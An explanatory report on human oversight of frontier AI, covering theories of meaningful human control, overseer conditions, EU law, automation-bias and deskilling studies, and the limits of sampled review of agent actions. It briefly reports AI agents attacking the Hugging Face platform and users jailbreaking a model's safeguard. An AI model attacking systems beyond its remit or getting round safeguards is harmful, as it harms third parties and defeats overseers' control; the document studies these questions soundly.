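# Meaningful human oversight of powerful AI, and why no single actor can secure it

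## What oversight of a technology is

Oversight of a technology is the power to find out what the technology and its makers do, to judge it, and to have it corrected or stopped. In civil aviation, for example, a regulator examines a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, investigators study crashes and near-misses, and if they find a fault the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type. There is much less oversight of frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. When a company decides to train such a model, and again when it decides to release it, somebody has to be able to learn what the company plans, weigh the danger and say no. The questions of who that should be and on whose behalf they should act are far from settled.

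By November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops and trains the Claude models, had itself decided to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two main reasons: to secure the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its conduct matches what its makers intend.

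Anthropic made the plan, judged its own safeguards too weak and stopped its own work. Everyone else learned of this from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software blog, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. The blogger still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is decent evidence that the delay happened, but it doesn't show that six weeks was long enough.

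Amodei himself does not want the decision to rest with developers alone. He has asked Congress for a regulator with the power to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's leaders published a rival proposal within hours. They want flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but do not say what role the state would play in enforcing them.

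The US government has so far worked through requests, orders and voluntary promises. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). In December the White House announced that six companies had promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A developer, a government, a hired auditor and a regulator that does not yet exist are all candidates for much the same oversight role.

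### Oversight and control

People, including drafters of laws and standards, often use oversight and control interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by when somebody acts and at what level of an organisation. On their account, people exercise control at the operational level, before or while a system runs. Oversight happens either afterwards or, at any time, at the level of management, policy and governance. They build on research about company boards, where control means being able to start, limit or end an action directly, and oversight means watching over what other people do.

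In a hospital, for example, an engineer exercises control by programming a dose limit into an infusion pump, and a nurse does so by halting the pump. A committee exercises oversight when it reviews last month's dosing errors.

Whether an arrangement counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. If the line and the inspection are separate systems, the inspector oversees the line. If they form one system, the inspector is a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop individual machine decisions, and the arrangement looks like control. They argue that management chooses between these descriptions and that the choice can affect how people run the system, so they want operators to document it.

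Manheim and Homewood treat oversight and control as two forms of supervision. For the question of who can say no to a powerful technology, it is more useful to treat control, in the narrow sense of direct intervention in a running system, as part of oversight because, as they observe, oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs some form of control. An inspector who finds a fault but cannot get anyone to switch the machine off has little more than information. This narrow sense of control excludes limits that engineers build in beforehand, which Manheim and Homewood count as control. This report calls those limits safeguards, and checking them is part of an overseer's work.

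Oversight can take place before, during or after deployment (the period when a system is in use). Before deployment, a developer can hire a red team, a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix the fault or hold the system back. During deployment, monitoring software can detect when a system departs from its usual pattern and alert a person, who can then step in. After deployment, companies can report accidents and near-misses. Reporting comes too late for anyone already harmed, but it may prevent similar accidents. Any of these measures can be ineffective if the people involved lack the knowledge, time or authority to act.

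Several people usually share oversight of a technology. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, often across several organisations. One of their cases is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. In such a hospital, a radiologist can correct the report on one patient, while a system designer checks accuracy across many patients and retrains the model if accuracy falls. A compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The radiologist, who sees one scan at a time, could easily miss a slow decline in accuracy.

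Gaube and colleagues focus on the use of a system for a specific task. That is too narrow for frontier models, because their developers make some of the most important decisions before any such task exists, including whether to train a model at all, how well to guard its weights, and whether to use the finished model to build its successor. Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule on this last decision, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A hospital that buys the model would never face that decision, so oversight has to cover developers as well as their models.

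### What makes a technology one of the most consequential

Review after the event is good enough for many technologies. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can sometimes reverse it. Manheim and Homewood use this case to show that later review is enough only if somebody can detect the error and repair it at an acceptable cost.

A nuclear war or an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it, so oversight must happen almost entirely beforehand. The harm would also reach people in distant countries, who have no vote in the country that built the weapon or housed the laboratory. An overseer who answers only to that country's citizens therefore does not answer to everyone at risk.

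The case for grouping frontier AI with these technologies rests more on forecasts than on the record, since no AI system has yet caused harm on such a scale. Even so, the heads of nine states and governments and of nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which calls its risks "inherently global". The risks listed are misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the systems themselves. The declaration shows that some governments and some developers now place frontier AI in the same class, but a diplomatic text is weak evidence of how likely the feared harms are.

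The three technologies differ a good deal in what an overseer would have to watch.

| Technology | Who builds it | Scarce inputs | How easily others can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments; nine states have them | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them | With difficulty: every further weapon needs its own fissile material, even for a builder who has the design |
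| Engineered pathogens | Governments, in past weapons programmes; in principle, skilled people in a modern laboratory | Practical laboratory skill, more than equipment, most of which has ordinary scientific uses | Easily once the organism exists, because it multiplies by itself |
| Frontier AI | A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China | Advanced chips in very large numbers, electricity, money and specialist researchers | Very easily after training, because the weights are a computer file; running the copy still takes chips |

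Inspectors can weigh uranium, and states have spent decades building treaties that rely on this, with uneven results. A model's weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. That explains why Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for the delay, and why it now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, as UA.News reports. The inputs are easier to oversee, because training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which an outsider can in principle count. This opportunity lasts only until training ends, after which the weights are a file that has to be guarded.

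### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

Very few companies work at the frontier, and they are close behind one another. Within ten days in November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models and the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He had a reason to make the race look close, because he was arguing that a six-week pause is a large sacrifice, but the November releases fit his description.

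None of those November models is available for download. Customers reach them over the internet, through the developer or a cloud company that hosts them, so the company hosting them can still turn them off. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. These open-weight models are useful to researchers and small companies, but a developer that regrets publishing one cannot recall the copies.

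An agent is an AI model that somebody has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and given a goal to pursue. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can work for hours, choosing each step in light of the last. An overseer then has a long trail of actions to follow, and some of them may have done damage by the time anyone looks. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When 22 states issued a joint declaration at the United Nations in September, they cited that attack as a reason for mandatory testing before release, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek news report.

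### Three levels of the question

Oversight of a frontier model has three levels. Technical oversight concerns whether people can understand the system well enough to know what it is doing, and whether they can stop it. Institutional oversight concerns who has the access to find out what it is doing and the duty to act. Political oversight concerns who decides what counts as acceptable, and by what right. An arrangement can do well at one level and badly at another, as Anthropic and the US government showed in June 2026.

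On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to a smaller group. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in the legal publication National Law Review, explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

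The off switch worked in this case, since the company withdrew a product that, by its own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Understanding the system, the other half of the technical question, went less well. Anthropic understood the government to believe that users could jailbreak Fable 5, or get round a safeguard meant to keep it from finding weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and did not justify a recall, and it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

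The institutional result was mixed too. The Commerce Department could issue a binding order, which is more than most would-be overseers can do. But it used export-control powers, and according to National Law Review there is no known earlier case of the United States using them against a particular frontier model. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had to obey a finding that it had no proper chance to examine. Anthropic is an interested party, but that same week it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, so its objection was to how officials had used such a power rather than to the idea of one.

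Oversight fared worst at the political level. The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and officials had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, as LBC reports. Without published reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or part of that dispute. One national government had also decided the matter for users worldwide, most of whom had no part in choosing that government.

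Other governments have begun to claim a role. Enikos.gr reports that 22 states met in September and declared that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, but neither the United States nor China joined them. Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Declaration, as did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The states that have endorsed the principle have little legal power over most frontier AI companies.

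## What makes oversight meaningful

A government could claim to honour September's 22-state declaration on human oversight by employing someone to approve whatever a machine does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had faced this problem more than ten years earlier and responded by calling for "meaningful" human control.

The phrase became common in the debate over weapons that pick and attack targets on their own after Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats who were about to discuss them. Article 36 is a British non-profit that works to prevent the harm certain weapons cause. It expected no state to defend a weapon that roamed about killing people without reporting to anyone. The harder case was a person who takes part in every attack by pressing a "fire button" each time a light comes on, but has no other information for deciding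 whether to attack.

Article 36 also looked at a weapon that armies already had. A commander chooses a target area, and after launch the weapon's sensors search it for anything that matches a programmed pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, which might be a tractor or a school bus. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can know what else is likely to be there and call off the attack. If the area is large or the search is long, she has to guess. Her control therefore depends on what she can know beforehand, even though the weapon makes the final choice of target in both cases.

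Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the demand for such control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The premises leave open how much knowledge or choice is enough. States have argued about the term "meaningful human control" in weapons negotiations ever since, and according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, it still has no universally accepted definition.

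### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They began with the older philosophical question of when people are responsible for what they do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered it in 1998 with a theory of "guidance control", which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was her own.

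A process is responsive to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise such a reason but be unable to act on it, as when she sees that a person in the street needs help but cannot leave the house. A process is a person's own if she accepts that others may judge her by its effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can fairly be judged by the result, but someone who acts under brainwashing has a good excuse.

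Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run through machines, so it applies to a whole system of software, sensors, operators and the rules they work under. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, and would have behaved differently had these been different. The "would have" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a military system reports whether children are present at a target, and let P be the claim that they are. The system tracks P only if both of these statements hold:

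- If P were true, the system would report P.
- If P were false, the system would not report P.

A good record does not show that a system responds to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, rather than by examining the animals. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system's response to human reasons can be tested by asking whether its behaviour would change when those reasons change. If a commander had reason to change her plan, for example, the system should change its behaviour accordingly.

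Tracking does not require the system to follow its user. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit against its passenger's wishes may still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may justly hold her to account for its effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver. He may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. With machines, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the operator. For example, a pilot ought to check that the cockpit systems will let him avoid a collision, but if the designers made that check impossible, the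 responsibility may be theirs.

The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a carmaker that knows the limits of its driving software and uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents to drivers. The drivers accept the responsibility but overestimate what the car can do. A frontier model developer and its customers could divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

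Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently have the knowledge to judge everything they should before sending out an autonomous drone, whatever official procedure requires of them. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to consider whether the drone can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained, among other things.

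### Whose reasons, and what if they settle nothing

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons. He draws on the theory of responsibility from which the idea of tracking came. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. If responding to those were enough for control, the addict would be in control. But he lacks the ability to act on his normative reasons, the good reasons he has to stop.

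This reading makes it hard to tell whose reasons a system tracks. Some defenders of the account use tracking to work out who is responsible, so that if a car responds to its driver's reasons, the driver is in control of it. But according to several moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone else. If slowing down would prevent an accident, the driver, the designer and the lawmaker all have the same reason to want the car to slow down. The car may respond perfectly to that reason, but its response doesn't show which of the three is in control.

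Veluwenkamp sees three ways for defenders to reply. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which conflicts with a popular family of moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they lose the support of the philosophical work on individual responsibility. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing instead. He finds this last option the most plausible.

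That last reply rescues the theory but leaves a problem for oversight. A machine that always did what there was most reason to do, and ignored everybody's instructions, would track normative reasons perfectly. Kozlovski (2025) raises a related doubt in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagining a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. An overseer, too, has to be able to correct a system based on what she actually concludes, even though she will sometimes be wrong, because a system that obeys her only when she is right is judging her conclusions.

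Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often don't settle what to do. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal in value either. Kozlovski thinks such choices are common and sometimes grave. An officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages must weigh deterrence against reconciliation when deciding whether to punish them or negotiate. There may be no common unit for measuring the two, in which case no amount of computing power would find the best answer.

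Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed that designers rank reasons on a "proximity scale", by how closely each one influences what the system does. In their example, which Kozlovski retells, Lucy asks to drive her automated car herself. The car hands over control, then takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Its rule is that a near reason, such as Lucy's wish to drive, counts only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, such as safety. The ranking works well enough in Lucy's case, but Kozlovski replies that in the mutiny it would impose precise weights on considerations that have none.

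Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and there are good reasons for either choice. The doctor who follows the recommendation may be able to show that it did not rest on a bad reason, which might be enough to clear her of blame. But she must also be able to justify the choice, and she cannot tell B's family why A came first unless she knows what trade-offs the designers built into the software.

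Kozlovski discusses several ways to cope and leaves developing them to later research. Designers could adopt a more precise version of the criteria, accepting that their choice of version is arbitrary. A person could commit herself to one option, which on the philosopher Ruth Chang's theory would create a new reason to prefer it. Or the software could decline to make recommendations in such cases, but this would severely limit its use if the cases are common.

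A defender of tracking and tracing can accept all this, because neither condition has to produce a single right answer. But somebody must then make the choice that the reasons leave open. One such choice is plausibly how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the benefits of a more capable model, and it can't be left to whoever happens to write the software's criteria.

### What the person in charge needs

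Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and specify little about the person whose job is to watch it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for that person in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that disregards her decisions by default.
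- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if she intervened. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for users and other people affected. A racist who oversees university admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use his position to override high rankings for applicants of colour.

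Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make somebody morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore compress their account into a formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

All four conditions come in degrees, and the degree needed depends on the setting. An assembly-line robot might need a stop button, while for admissions software it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues do not try to settle how much is enough in a given case, so a regulator who adopted their conditions would still have to decide that.

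Employers influence whether a person can meet these conditions. A personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and keep the selection fair may find these duties in conflict, and her intentions may drift towards the one her employer rewards. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can make fitting intentions more likely by making the work satisfying, though this won't reform someone with ill intent.

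### Four overseers

Applying both accounts to four imaginary overseers shows where they agree and what they miss.

A clerk in a benefits office approves every decision that the software puts in front of her. She is free to refuse, so she has causal power. If she has no means of telling a good decision from a bad one, she lacks epistemic access. Her record of approvals does not prove this, because the software may have been right every time. Nozick's conditionals suggest a better test, whether she would have refused a wrong decision, and an auditor could check by slipping a few in. If she has the information but has stopped looking at it because the software has been reliable for so long, Sterz and colleagues would attribute the failure to self-control or intentions. The system might still pass the tracing test if an engineer understands it and accepts responsibility for it, even though the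 clerk only signs off on its decisions.

A safety researcher at a company sees that a new model is dangerous, but her managers decide whether to release it and can ignore her. She lacks the causal power that meaningful oversight requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would consider the managers instead, who may know enough to answer for the release. If the managers do not understand her warning, the tracing condition fails, because the person who understands the danger is not one of the people responsible for the release.

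Lack of choice may also change how people see their own part in events. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured feelings about a single scenario, so it is only weak evidence about how professionals behave, but it suggests that an employer who gives an expert no say may also weaken her sense of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

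Suppose an official can press a button to shut down a widely used model, but has only thirty seconds to decide after an alert. He has the power to intervene but lacks epistemic access, because he cannot find out in that time whether the alert is genuine or what a shutdown would do to the hospitals that depend on the model. Even less time can be enough if the overseer already knows what she needs to know. Sterz and colleagues therefore count someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker as an effective overseer. The official could have come closer to her position by working out in advance which alerts justify a shutdown, but that would also have taken time.

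The last overseer is a dictator who commands the most capable AI system in his country. He understands it thoroughly, receives truthful reports, has time to think and can switch it off whenever he likes. The system tracks his reasons, because it does what he wants and would act differently if he changed his mind. It also passes the tracing test, which requires him to understand what the system does and that other people may justly condemn him for it, but doesn't require him to care.

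Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results. They describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack. In their view, she is culpable because she meets both conditions. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

The dictator also has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so only the condition of fitting intentions could rule him out. He fails it if his role is to protect the public and he uses the system to persecute them. But he can define his own role, and a kind dictator would meet the condition however the role was defined. Veluwenkamp's version of tracking would also exclude the cruel dictator but not the kind one, since a system that followed normative reasons would not help the cruel one.

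Even under the kind dictator, nobody else can find out what he is doing with the system, challenge his judgement or take the switch away from him. If he turns cruel, or dies and leaves the system to a cruel successor, his subjects have no remedy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control requires a suitable framework of social and legal rules, but neither of their two conditions requires that anyone be able to enforce those rules against the person at the top.

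### Conditions for a society's oversight

A society needs what a single overseer needs, and also some power over its overseers. This report synthesizes the five conditions below from these accounts, none of which proposes them as a list.

| Condition | What it requires | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can find out what developers plan and what their systems do, without relying only on the developers' word | Epistemic access; tracking of facts |
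| Competence | Overseers understand the information and can keep their attention on it | Epistemic access and self-control; the understanding that tracing requires |
| Time | Overseers can reach a judgement before the harm becomes irreversible | The official with thirty seconds |
| Power to stop | The overseers' decision actually halts or changes what a developer or a system does | Causal power; tracking of reasons |
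| Answerability | Overseers have to justify their decisions to other people, who can overrule or replace them | Tracing and Kozlovski's organ example, extended to deal with the dictator |

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. Time deserves separate treatment because more information cannot make up for a lack of it. A longer report would only make it harder for the official to decide in thirty seconds. Liu and Xu cite a definition of meaningful human control that mentions "adequate timeframes".

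An overseer can be strong on one condition and weak on another. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, for example, showed a clear power to stop a model but little answerability.

The list omits fitting intentions because a society cannot inspect its officials' motives and does better to judge them by their decisions. But voters or legislators usually dismiss an official after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for an engineered epidemic, so they still have good reason to care about whom they appoint.

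Answerability can also make overseers timid. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid explaining herself. She has less to gain from doing so if she must also account for the outputs she approves.

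## Whether a human reviewer is enough

Lawmakers who want people to oversee machines have mostly asked for a reviewer who checks a system's decisions and can reject them. Two well-known provisions of European law require such a reviewer to do more than sign off.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, obliges suppliers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

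- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

The reviewer is there mainly to catch risks that get past the Act's other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these safeguards, which include risk management, data governance, record keeping and cybersecurity. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from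 this rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though they can detain an innocent person because of a false match.

Suppliers do not have to comply yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A separate chapter of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models.

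Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and already in force. It restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. A bank can't avoid the rule by paying an employee to confirm every loan refusal the software makes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators require the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

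A supplier can meet Article 14 by making it possible for a reviewer to intervene. But the reviewer may not notice when she should intervene, and lawmakers can do little more than assume that she will.

### Green's case against the policies

Green (2022) examined that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, most of them laws or bills, on how people should oversee government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow software's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

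Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of them asks. Second, and as a result, adding a reviewer makes an unreliable algorithm appear safe, so an agency can adopt one it could not otherwise defend. If the algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the decision.

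The second flaw is more serious for oversight as a whole. A useless reviewer does the most harm when legislators trust her and stop asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

Green's conclusion depends on how badly reviewers perform. He drew on research published before 2022, when few officials had used anything like today's language models. Later experiments, most of them on doctors, largely support him on automation bias, but the evidence on lost skills is mixed.

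### Automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

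Experience therefore helped, but the experts were still wrong more often than right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, with only five radiologists in the most experienced group, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good commercial system would be. It is hard to say which way that biases the result, because radiologists may become suspicious when errors are frequent but be unprepared for them when they are rare.

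Pilots have made similar mistakes. The World Economic Forum cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional crews missed problems the automation had not flagged, or followed faulty prompts without checking them. Error rates reached around 55%, even when crews had the information to catch the fault.

Article 14's remedy is to keep overseers aware of the danger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough. It includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and that it does not establish how large the effects are or how long they last.

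Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians must have failed to use much of what it could have told them. A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem by telling staff to be more suspicious. Reviewers need some independent way to tell when to distrust the machine.

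### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why that independent ability might disappear. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then keep her on to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people keep up a skill by using it, and she now seldom does. When she has to act, something unusual has gone wrong and she is out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

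The best-known medical evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software to highlight suspicious growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

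Before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline towards the average would be normal.

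The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, which is no better than before they had the software. Deskilling could explain this if it cancelled out the software's help, but so could anything else that lowered detection that winter, with or without the software.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after it was taken away. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3%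 afterwards, but the change from the first phase to the last was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

This trial has weaknesses too. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they would have been improving anyway over nearly two years. Pedersen and colleagues raise the second objection to a three-year Japanese study that also found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described the study as a reassuring signal.

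The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer works alongside the system every day.

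Three months is also very little time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. If so, the Polish doctors lost attention more than ability. The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, but this may not solve a problem of attention. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their examinations unaided, and their detection rate still fell.

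### Twenty harmful actions in 100,000

A radiologist or endoscopist at least looks at every case, but nobody can check everything a large group of AI agents does. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the consequences.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Its reviewers inspect a random 2% of the actions, or 2,000, and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. On average, the daily sample will contain 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 harmful actions, and the reviewers will catch 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 harmful actions a day.

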